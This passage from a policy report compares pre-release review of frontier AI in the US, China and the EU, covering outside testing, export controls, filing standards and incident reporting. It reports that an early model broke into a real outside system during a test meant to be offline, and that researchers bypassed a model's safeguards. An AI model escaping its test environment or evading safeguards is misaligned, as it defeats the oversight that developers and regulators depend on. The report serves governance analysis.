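Outside testers have had little time to look for any of this. METR (2026) had access to Mythos 5.1 for 10 business days before its release in September. METR ran a few tests but relied mainly on background trends and on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR drafted its summary, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR approved it.

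METR (2026) published observations on Mythos 5.2 at the model's release on November 9, but they dated from September 23 and concerned an early snapshot. Testing early gives a developer time to fix what the testers find, but someone then has to check that the conclusions still apply to the finished model.

Developers can also take months to notice what happened in a test. In January 2026 an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a real outside system during a test that was supposed to have no internet connection. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed the episode, which stayed undiscovered in its records until August. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

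### When a verdict goes out of date

A verdict that was right at release can be wrong a few months later. Users may connect the model to tools that the reviewers never tried, which can improve its capabilities as much as training it with several times more compute. The developer may also change the safeguards. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, two months after the model's release, Anthropic cut its biology blocks by about 85 percent to reduce false alarms, while still barring work in fields such as virology. An authority that had approved Fable 5 in June would have approved a different system from the one in use after that change, even if the weights were the same.

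New evidence can change a model's risk assessment even if the model stays the same. In its August risk report, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low", citing the recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. IST concludes that testing before release is necessary but can't be the main means of control, and argues for staged deployment and repeated authorization.

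*Staged release* produces far more evidence than a laboratory can. If vetted customers use a model 10,000 times a day for 30 days without a dangerous failure, the upper bound on the failure rate falls to 0.001 percent, a hundredth of the bound after 3,000 trials. The bound holds only if someone would notice a failure. Vetted customers are also unlikely to attempt serious misuse, so staged release reveals accidents better than it shows what criminals could do. Anthropic already separates its users in this way. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organizations in cybersecurity and biomedical research to apply for the less restricted version.

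An authority could also make approval temporary and repeat the tests when it expires, or sooner if the developer loosens a safeguard or adds a powerful tool. Repeated testing would have caught the change to Fable 5's biology blocks. It would be less likely to catch an unfamiliar kind of behavior unless the authority added new tests each time, which would take time from specialists it also needs for new models.

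A *safety margin* means taking precautions before a model clearly needs them. Because Fable 5.1 was better at hacking than earlier models, Anthropic set its cyber safeguards more cautiously and accepted that they would block some harmless work. An authority could similarly treat a model as CB-2 when its scores came close to that threshold. Some legitimate researchers would lose access, and to set the size of the margin, the authority would need to estimate how much better the model might get with new tools.

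The strictest response is to refuse approval when the evidence is inconclusive. In the approval model for medicines, refusal was the best choice when the danger was high and the test was weak. But requiring proof of safety would block every model, because no number of clean trials brings the upper bound on the failure rate, 3/*n*, to zero. The authority would have to set an acceptable failure rate. For a limit of one in 100,000, a developer would need 300,000 clean trials, which is feasible for short automated tests but not for eight-week laboratory studies.

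For harms too rare or too severe to measure this way, the decision would depend on the safety case, and the authority could require stronger evidence for releases that are harder to reverse. It might accept doubtful evidence for a release to a hundred vetted hospitals, whose access the developer can cut off the same day, but it shouldn't do so for an open-weight model, which the developer can't recall.

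## Government review of new models in the United States

No American law requires developers to get approval before releasing frontier models, but the federal government reviews many of them. These reviews began under voluntary agreements with companies. In June 2026 the government used export law to bar foreigners from two Anthropic models, and Anthropic withdrew both from all its customers.

### Testing by agreement

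In 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic each signed an agreement with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that houses CAISI. The agreements gave NIST access to major new models before and after release but did not provide for public transparency about the tests, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026.

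This testing is voluntary, so a developer can refuse it without breaking the law. The agreements also give CAISI no power to delay a release, even if the results are worrying.

Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview in April made officials want more than this. In March, after a dispute over military use of Anthropic's models, the Pentagon had declared the company a "supply chain risk", effectively blacklisting it. *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (Axios, 2026) reported that by early May the White House was preparing guidance to let agencies use the new models despite that label, and was considering an order that would give the government a formal role in vetting all new models before release. The blogger stephenvantran (2026) quoted Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, as saying that companies would release models once they were "proven safe, just like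 an FDA drug".

An executive order directs federal agencies. It can't impose a new duty on a private company unless Congress has already given the government that power. In *An "FDA for AI" at the White House?*, Rozenshtein, Frazier and Ball (2026) discussed why the executive branch lacks clear authority to make vetting compulsory. They also discussed a voluntary alternative that Frazier and Ball had proposed, in which CAISI would do the testing.

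Trump was due to sign an order on May 21 but called off the ceremony, saying he disliked "certain aspects" of the text. He reportedly did so after calls from his former AI czar David Sacks and technology executives (Mitchell, 2026). The abandoned draft had also described its prescreening as voluntary (The Washington Times, 2026). The version he signed twelve days later explicitly stated that it should not be read as a licensing requirement.

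### The order of June 2

Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), required agencies to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities within 60 days. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could ask whether a model it was building would be covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it early to "trusted partners", and work with officials to choose those partners. If a developer planned to let partners use a model for six weeks before its general release, officials could first see it about ten weeks before the public did.

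The order covers models based on hacking ability alone, so it would not cover a model that was good at designing pathogens but mediocre at hacking. Because the benchmark is classified, a developer may have to ask the government whether a model is covered.

The order sets no penalty for a company that declines to take part. It states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a company couldn't sue under it over a slow or unfair review. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps in coverage if major developers stay out, and notes that the order provides no new money.

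The disclaimer only prevents officials from using that section of the order as authority for a licensing system. Another clause preserves whatever powers agencies already have by law, and the Commerce Department used one of them ten days later.

### Fable 5 and the export letter

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, more than seven weeks before the agencies' deadline to finish the framework. It had let the government test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the release. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around those safeguards. An administration official told Axios that the government had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026).

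On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license before any foreigner could use either model, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic faced financial and civil penalties if it disobeyed. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two legal grounds cited in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the department require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

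The law firm Mayer Brown considers the use of both novel. The department had apparently never treated an AI model itself as a controlled item. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had said that letting a foreigner use software over the internet is not an export if no code or technology is transferred. A bill in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it lacked that power. Although the military intelligence rule concerns particular countries, the letter covered every foreigner in the world. One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued to have the directive set aside.

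The evidence behind the letter is also disputed. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government had supplied only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company reported that Amazon's technique had led Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Every other model Anthropic tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but other researchers had access to the models and could check it. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the problem, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

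On June 26, a second letter from Lutnick let Anthropic's foreign employees and a list of approved organizations use Mythos 5, but kept the restrictions on Fable 5. The department lifted all the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier, a small AI program that screens requests. Anthropic says that the classifier blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time, but also stops more harmless requests during routine coding. The government's intervention did change the product, but it probably improved security only slightly if weaker models could do the same thing.

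Also on June 26, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) mentions a request but no order, though OpenAI had just seen what could happen to a company that refused.

### A private framework and a public accord

The White House went over the framework with leading AI companies on August 4. Forlini (2026) reports in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that it had no plans to publish the text. The companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, according to Nolan (2026) in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*. People in the industry told Semafor that companies the government hadn't briefed might stay out of the framework because they didn't know enough about it. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*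 (2026), advocacy groups asked Trump to publish the framework.

On September 29 Trump signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which owns xAI) on how the companies would police themselves. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, did not sign. The accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It is voluntary; *President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (Free Press Journal, 2026) quotes a description of it as "morally binding".

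The accord had no dates until December 3, when the six companies met the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists what they agreed to do:

- **by December 31, 2026:** form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls
- **by January 31, 2027:** have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance

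The controls are meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. That is a sensible priority after the break-in at Hugging Face and the British hacking test. But the auditors have no set date to finish, and a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor, even if the audit hasn't started.

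No statute requires companies to keep these promises, and the administration has announced no penalty for breaking them. The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive business practices, so it might bring a case against a company that falsely claimed in public to have kept the accord, but probably not against one that simply withdrew.

### Whether this amounts to approval

The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, calls the present system "de facto licensing" that is "voluntary" in name only. It argues that Trump has in effect taken control of what standards models must meet, who gets early access and when the public can use them. The libertarian Cato Institute agrees, calling the arrangement "a licensing system in disguise". Lutnick encouraged this reading when he wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as Enterprise AI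 World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports.

The American system lacks the compulsory experiments in Carpenter's definition of approval, since a developer can decline both the CAISI tests and the 30-day review. The government has something like a veto, but it has used it only after release, and its legal authority to do so is uncertain. The veto also worked as well as it did partly because Anthropic couldn't tell which customers were foreigners. A developer that checked its customers' passports could have kept selling to Americans.

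Even so, a voluntary review is less voluntary when refusing it is risky. Suppose a 30-day wait for review would cost a developer $100 million in lost sales, and an order to withdraw the model would cost $1 billion. The developer should accept the wait if skipping it would raise the chance of such an order by more than 10 percentage points. After June, a company with a model as good at hacking as Mythos 5 could easily believe the risk was that high, though a company whose model was unremarkable at hacking would have much less to fear.

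The claim is about half right. For the few developers of the models most capable of hacking, the practice now works much like approval at the point of release, but without the certainty of approval. Anthropic worked with government testers before launching its model and still had to withdraw it three days after launch. A drug company can also lose FDA approval, but it knows which standard it had to meet.

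Little is public about the reviews themselves. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, some of them on still unreleased models, according to AI Law Wiki (2026). That total doesn't show how long the tests took or whether developers changed anything as a result. The clearest public cases of delay are Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6, and the clearest case of a change is the new classifier. Eighteen days passed between the first export letter and the end of the controls. The public record is too limited to show whether the reviews are catching dangerous models or mostly confirming what the developers already knew.

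### Who the testers answer to

CAISI, as the center is now called, has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why. According to an Associated Press article published by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the center receives only $10 million a year. In April the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in.

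Two former officials told the Associated Press that the government had recently asked CAISI officials to report informally to a White House office. Reuters, citing The Information, had reported in October that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the center.

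Critics worry that the White House could alter or suppress findings that the technology industry disliked. Others think being closer to the president could bring the center more influence and money, which it needs. CAISI was never fully independent, since the president can also dismiss the commerce secretary. The new arrangement is more worrying because the center no longer publishes its test results. If it did, outsiders could at least see when officials had ignored them.

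### Favor and retaliation

A government that can hold up a company's most valuable product can ask for concessions in return. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, argues that White House vetting would give an administration this power over AI developers. A company might agree to change how its chatbot answers political questions or drop its objections to a military contract, and neither concession would need to appear in any official decision. Cato considers the danger especially great for AI because models produce speech. It also lists tools an administration could use against a company it disliked, including the supply chain label and export controls. The government used both against Anthropic within about three months.

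There is some reason to suspect that the June episode was retaliation. The government was already in a dispute with Anthropic, and its letter gave no details of the security concern. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export control bureau, told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that no such review was required. If Anthropic's tests are right, competitors that received no such letter were selling models that could do the same thing.

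But security is a plausible explanation too. Officials had a report of a working bypass in a model closely related to the best hacking model in the world, and they had only days to judge it. They asked Anthropic to pause before resorting to an order, which they lifted in less than three weeks, and they asked OpenAI to limit its release as well. The tip came from Amazon, which competes with Anthropic but is also one of its largest investors, so it is unlikely to have helped officials harm the company. The public evidence doesn't settle which explanation is right, which is a good reason not to decide such cases in private.

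After the June order, the White House denied that it was conducting oversight of AI models (Daily, Halse and colleagues, 2026, *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*). An official told Axios during the export episode that Trump "does not want to hurt the industry". Sacks had pressed for a voluntary system because he thought a licensing agency would end up serving the largest companies.

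Discretion lets the government act quickly in an emergency. It acted within three days of Fable 5's release, while an agency that had to hold a hearing first might have needed weeks. Secrecy can also help, because developers can't train a model to pass a test they haven't seen. These are reasons for short emergency orders and secret test questions, but they don't explain why the rules for taking part must be secret. The White House gave Semafor no reason for keeping those rules secret.

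### What a statute would change

Cato would prefer no FDA-style approval, but it thinks even a formal system set up by Congress would be better than the present one, because the government would have to publish its reasons and companies could appeal. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Nolan reports that Representative Trahan argues that oversight belongs in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned". The MONITOR Act would write approval into law.

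If such a law had been in force in June, and had let the government block only models that gave attackers an ability they couldn't get elsewhere, officials would have had to compare Fable 5 with models already on sale. On Anthropic's evidence, they would have found no such ability and had no grounds to act. A deadline for that comparison, such as ten days, would have limited the damage if officials had blocked the model before testing it. An appeal would have let a judge read the report in private and ask why only one company had received a letter.

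Under export law, Anthropic had few of these protections. The Export Control Reform Act exempts most decisions from the usual rules on judicial review, so a challenger has to argue that the government exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, not just that its decision was unreasonable. The lawsuit by Anthropic's customer argues that the government exceeded its powers. But the controls ended after 18 days, much sooner than most courts would have ruled.

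A written criterion in a statute would give a court, a journalist or a rival company something to compare the decision with. It wouldn't remove politics, because officials would still have to judge whether an ability was really new, and a president could appoint people who judged it differently for friends and enemies. Appeals also help less when a model is out of date within months. Congress would also have to limit the use of export controls on models sold within the United States. Otherwise an official who couldn't meet the new law's standard could send another export-control letter instead.

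## Duties before release in China and the European Union

In China, many AI services need clearance from the internet regulator before a company can offer them to the public. In the European Union, the developer of a frontier model has to assess the model's risks and report the results, but can then release it without waiting for an answer.

### Who has to file in China

China's system is based on the central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which took effect in August 2023. The measures cover services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. They exempt research and development, as well as business and industrial products that don't serve the public directly.

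An April 2023 draft of the measures would have required a security assessment for every public service. According to the Library of Congress (2023), the final measures require one only for services "with public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities", which roughly means services that could influence what large numbers of people think or do. A chatbot open to everyone would normally count. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026) describes the same test in China's 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms and its 2023 rules on synthetic media. Because the test is based on a service's influence on the public rather than its model's ability, a small company's chatbot may need clearance while a much stronger model that a developer uses only in its own laboratory does not.

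The company first assesses itself, and *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*, a 2024 technical document, requires it to submit the assessment report when it files. It also submits its user agreement, its rules for the people who label training data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions. The company files with the local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, and the national CAC completes the filing. A company that only builds an application on another company's filed model can register the application with the local office instead.

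In practice, a company can't launch a covered service until the CAC has completed the filing, so the requirement is more than a formality. It comes close to approval as Carpenter defines it, even though the company runs the compulsory experiments itself, as drug companies also do. It is less clear whether a developer needs clearance just to post a model's weights online, because the measures regulate services.

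### The pass marks

*Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, sets out the tests. It took effect on November 1, 2025, and lists 31 types of risk. A company has to write a bank of test questions covering all of them, and separate banks of questions the model should refuse and questions it should answer.

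| Test | Smallest question bank | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the answer free of the 31 risks? | 2,000 | 1,000 checked by people and 1,000 by software | at least 90 percent |
| Does the model refuse what it should? | 500 | 300 | at least 95 percent refused |
| Does it answer what it should? | 500 | 300 | at most 5 percent refused |

The standard's main text requires the 90 percent mark. The two refusal rates are in an appendix of reference methods, but a company that missed them could still expect trouble with its filing, because the standard as a whole supports the filing process. Baidu, Alibaba and DeepSeek were among the organizations that drafted the standard. Its English translators say it is unclear how far the government can enforce the stricter parts, given how fiercely Chinese AI companies compete.

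The first eight risks are mainly political. They include inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the national image and encouraging separatism, along with terrorism, pornography and false information. Another nine concern discrimination. The remaining 14 cover matters such as copyright, privacy, defamation and inaccurate answers in sensitive services like medicine.

The questions a model should answer have to cover China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so it can't pass by refusing to discuss politics. It must answer them without producing the forbidden content.

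The standard's 31 risks do not explicitly include biological weapons, hacking or loss of human control. An examiner could treat a recipe for a pathogen as a danger to national security or to somebody's health, but the standard doesn't require any questions about pathogens. Examiners also test what a model writes in reply to a question, whereas the hacking exercises in Britain tested what a model did with tools and a network connection. The standard's closest requirement to these concerns is that models be checked regularly for backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that a particular input triggers.

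The pass marks would be far too low for catastrophic risks anyway. A model can give 100 bad answers out of 1,000 and still pass. It also does not have to do well on each risk. A bank of 2,000 questions needs only 50 on any one political risk, so a model that failed all 50 would lose about 2.5 percentage points. In the refusal test, as few as 20 of the 500 questions, or 4 percent, may cover a single risk, so a model could fail all of them and stay within the 5 percent allowance. A regulator might accept such a margin for rude or biased answers but would be unlikely to accept it for instructions on making a virus.

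### What changed in 2025 and 2026

China amended its Cybersecurity Law in October 2025 to add provisions on AI safety and development, effective January 1, 2026, according to *人工智能月刊* (2025), a monthly bulletin from the law firm Merits & Tree. In April 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China and four other departments issued measures on human-like services, such as AI companions, which came into force in July. GMT8 Press' *State Internet Information Office and four other departments* (2026) reports that these measures impose security duties from a service's launch to its closure.

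Regulators have also been removing products that broke the rules. Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026) reports that the first phase of a CAC campaign dealt with more than 14,000 AI products. That is over six times the number of services and applications that had completed filing or registration by the end of October. The total doesn't show how many products had skipped filing and how many had broken the rules after completing it. If most had skipped it, the system's main weakness would be that small providers can ignore it, however good the tests are.

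These changes mostly extended the system to more services and more everyday harms. A government-backed AI safety framework from September 2025 discusses weapons and loss of control, but it is guidance and sets no standard that models must pass. China's planning agency said in July 2026 that it would speed up work on a general AI law, which could make tests for these risks compulsory.

### How long clearance takes

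The Cyberspace Administration of China's latest count, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), reports that 1,245 generative AI services had completed filing and another 955 applications had completed registration by October 31. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reported 446 new filings in 2025, for a total of 748, so companies completed another 497 in the first ten months of 2026.

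In September and October alone, 133 services completed filing. The hypothetical American authority, at 30 applications a year, would take more than four years to handle that many. The comparison overstates the Chinese system's advantage, because most of these services are far less capable than frontier models, and reading a chatbot's answers is much easier than testing whether a model can take over a network. But it shows that a government can clear many AI products if it keeps each review narrow.

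The best figure on waiting times comes from Beijing, where city officials said in February 2026 that one-on-one guidance had cut the average filing time from four months to two, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). For a model replaced after a year, this would reduce the wait from a third of its useful life to a sixth. However, the officials were describing their own success, and an average for completed filings leaves out companies that gave up or were still waiting. If officials count only the time after they accept the papers, guidance before that point could also lower the average without getting the service to customers any sooner.

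Apple waited much longer to launch in China. Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, reached American users in October 2024, but the CAC did not announce its filing until July 15, 2026. The Beijing News' *网信部门发布7款提供手机端侧生成式人工智能服务已备案信息* (2026) lists it among seven services that run on phones. *Apple Intelligence finally gets regulatory approval in China* (Tate, 2026) reports that Apple will work with Baidu and Alibaba. The 21-month gap suggests that foreign companies face obstacles that Beijing's two-month average doesn't capture. It is a poor measure of the regulator's speed, though, because Apple also had to find Chinese partners and may not have applied until late.

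Updates seem to receive much less scrutiny. The standard requires the company to carry out another in-house safety assessment after an important update. The CAC's notice for September and October recorded a change to only one existing filing, when more than 1,100 services were on the list. Developers must have altered many more models than that in two months, so most updates are probably never recorded in the register.

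### Before a frontier model goes on sale in Europe

Under the EU's AI Act, the developer of a model above the compute threshold for systemic risk has duties that begin before release. It must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will, so the notice may be due before training has finished. The developer must then evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and assess and reduce the systemic risks. It must also protect the model from theft and keep technical documents that the Commission can request.

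The Act leaves the details of these duties fairly open. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out one way to fulfill them, and the Commission accepts a signatory's adherence to the code as a way to show compliance. The code's chapter on safety and security names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; hacking; loss of control over the model; and harmful manipulation of people. The Chinese standard doesn't name the first three.

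A signatory first writes a safety framework, which has to define levels of risk in measurable terms and state which levels the signatory would accept. It then tests the model, normally with help from independent evaluators, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Setting the levels in advance should prevent the kind of doubt about the passing score that Mowshowitz raised over Mythos 5.2, although the signatory still chooses the levels.

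Finally, the signatory sends the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report. The report describes the model, the tests, the precautions and the company's reasons for going ahead, including the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold. According to the law firm BCLP, the report is due before the company places the model on the market. But if the AI Office believes a company is acting in good faith, the company can send a short interim report and deliver the full one up to 15 business days later.

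The company doesn't need the AI Office's approval before release. The office doesn't have to reply to the company's report, and a company that has sent an adequate one can start selling the same day. The Commission can demand changes or a recall later. According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, the company has to go through the risk process again before a significant update.

Suppose that Heron, the hypothetical model that can take over a water plant's network, is above the EU's compute threshold. In the EU, its developer would have to assess Heron's hacking ability and describe it in the report, but could still begin sales on June 1 if it judged its safeguards good enough. In China, a developer that sold Heron only to water utilities would probably not need to file. If it offered Heron to the public, it would need clearance. If clearance took two months, the developer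 could apply in March and launch by June 1. But the examiners could clear Heron without anyone having tested it on a water plant.

### Who signed the code

The developer duties took effect on August 2, 2025, and the Commission could begin enforcing them a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. For models released before the duties took effect, developers have until August 2, 2027 to comply.

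Kroet (2025) reported that 26 companies were among the first to sign the code, in August 2025. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* now lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter. Most of the others are smaller companies such as Aleph Alpha and Pleias, and the safety chapter is relevant only to the few developers whose models pose systemic risk.

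Meta declined to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and no major Chinese developer has signed it. These companies are still subject to the AI Act if they put models on the European market, but they must show compliance in some other way. Signing is voluntary and affects how a company shows compliance more than what it must do. It may still matter for safety, because the AI Office will find it easier to check a company against detailed commitments than against the general wording of the law.

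### Conformity assessment for high-risk uses

The AI Act has a stricter procedure for particular uses of AI, but not for frontier models as such. Before selling a *high-risk system*, such as software that ranks job applicants or decides who gets a loan, a provider must complete a *conformity assessment*. This checks that the system meets legal requirements on matters such as data quality, record-keeping, accuracy and human supervision. The provider then signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE mark, which also appears on toys and electrical goods in Europe.

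For most stand-alone uses, including hiring and credit, the provider carries out the check itself. Some biometric systems need an outside examiner, known as a *notified body*. So do many products that already required one before the AI Act, such as medical devices with AI as a safety component. The closest the Act comes to drug-style approval is the notified body's power to refuse a certificate, without which the manufacturer can't sell the product.

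A program that sorts emergency-room patients could therefore need a certificate, while the general-purpose model inside it would need only the tests and documents. This follows the argument that regulators should judge AI where people use it. As a result, the examiner may have to judge an application without knowing much about the model it depends on, although the Act requires the model's developer to give some technical information to companies that build on it.

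Few of these checks are compulsory yet. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed the duties for stand-alone systems when it came into force on July 27, 2026, six days before they were due to apply. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) calls the postponement the amendment's most significant change.

- **Stand-alone high-risk uses**, such as hiring, education, credit and law enforcement: from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027
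- **AI in products that other EU safety laws cover**, such as medical devices and machinery: from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028

The EU postponed some duties mainly because it wasn't ready. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) cites late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities and conformity assessment, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected. The amendment did not postpone the duties for frontier models, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that it gave the AI Office a larger role in enforcement.

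An approval law could face the same delay. If Congress banned the sale of models without a certificate, but nobody had written the test or appointed the examiners by the starting date, it would have to postpone the rule or halt sales of safe and dangerous models alike. The EU missed the first of its deadlines despite having two years to prepare, and the systems involved are much easier to test than a frontier model.

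### Speed, cost and effect on releases

China's filing system probably delays a typical launch by months, while the European reporting duty adds no official waiting period. A European launch could still be delayed if the developer had not finished its tests or wanted to settle a question with the AI Office first. Some of that delay would be useful, because the developer would spend it looking for dangers it might otherwise have missed.

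The direct cost of the Chinese tests looks modest. For a text-only service, people have to check at least 4,000 items of training data, 1,000 answers and 600 responses to the refusal questions. At two minutes each, that would take one person about 190 hours, or five working weeks. Writing the questions, filtering the training data and updating the keyword list every week would add much more work, and a service that also produces images or video needs further samples. The expense would be minor for a large developer, but the wait and the paperwork might burden a start-up more than the testing.

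The European duties require much more expert work on each model, because a company has to measure abilities such as hacking and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. CSET judged that the safety chapter went "far beyond current industry practices". That may be less true of the largest developers now. Anthropic already publishes long system cards and risk reports that cover much of the same material, so the extra work for a company like that may mostly be adapting existing documents, while a new competitor would have to build the whole process.

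It is hardest to tell whether either system has kept something dangerous off the market. The CAC's notices list services that completed filing, not the ones that failed, withdrew or changed their models to pass, so the 1,245 completed filings could reflect careful screening or an examination that almost everyone eventually passes. The growth in filings is evidence that clearance has not stifled Chinese AI services, but it doesn't show how many more there would have been without it.

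The European Commission has had enforcement powers over frontier models only since August 2026, and the full model reports go to the AI Office, not the public. A released model with a complete report is weak evidence that the duty works, because the company might have released the same model with the same safeguards anyway. A record of what each company changed between its first tests and its launch, and why, would be better evidence. The AI Office could collect this from the reports it already receives and publish it without naming the companies. In China, the CAC could add the number of refusals and withdrawals to the notice it issues every two months.

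## Incident reports, monitoring and recall after release

In May 1999 the FDA approved rofecoxib, an arthritis painkiller that the drug company Merck sold as Vioxx. It was easier on the stomach than older painkillers, and more than 80 million people took it. In September 2004 Merck withdrew it worldwide because it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

There had been a warning in 2000, when a trial of about 8,000 patients found at least four times as many heart attacks among those on Vioxx as among those on naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck suggested that naproxen protected the heart, and the results couldn't rule that out because nobody in the trial took a placebo. A later trial, which Merck had started to find out whether Vioxx prevented growths in the colon, showed that Vioxx itself raised the risk. Among about 2,600 patients, 1.5 in every 100 on Vioxx had a heart attack,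 stroke or similar event each year, compared with 0.78 in every 100 on a placebo.

That is about 7 extra events a year per 1,000 patients. A doctor with 50 patients on Vioxx would have seen one extra event about every three years, among people old enough to have heart attacks without the drug. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and colleagues estimated in 2005 that the drug had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

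Drug companies must tell the FDA about serious, unexpected side effects within 15 days, and doctors and patients can report them voluntarily. These reports work well for detecting rare, distinctive injuries, such as liver failure in healthy young people, but poorly for detecting an increase in a common condition. After Vioxx, Congress told the FDA to build a system, now called Sentinel, that searches the insurance claims and medical records of millions of patients and compares people who took a drug with people who didn't.

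AI will probably cause some harms that a single report can reveal and others that show up only in data on many cases. A model breaking out of a test environment is so unusual that one report is enough to start an investigation. But if a model made bank fraud 10 percent more common, each fraud would look like any other, and a regulator would need something like Sentinel, the FDA's system for monitoring drug safety, to notice the increase. Such a system could perhaps be built on banks' records. So far the laws on frontier AI rely mainly on reports of single incidents.

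### From a warning sign to a report

Someone first has to detect the incident. The developer can monitor what its models do, and the EU's Code of Practice also expects it to check police reports, news, social media and research papers. The developer then decides whether the event meets the legal definition of a reportable incident and, if it does, reports it to an authority. Both may investigate the cause. The developer corrects the fault and, if that isn't enough, withdraws the model, whether or not it is ordered to.

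The developer normally classifies the event alone, and that classification determines whether the authority hears about it. The table follows the code's text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the California law as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the summary of the July FRONTIER Act from Representative Trahan's office, and New York's RAISE Act as amended.

| Rule | What counts as an incident | Deadline | Recipient | Maximum penalty |
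|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; violations of fundamental rights; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; serious cybersecurity breach | after the developer learns of its model's involvement: 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity, 10 for a death, 15 for the rest | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
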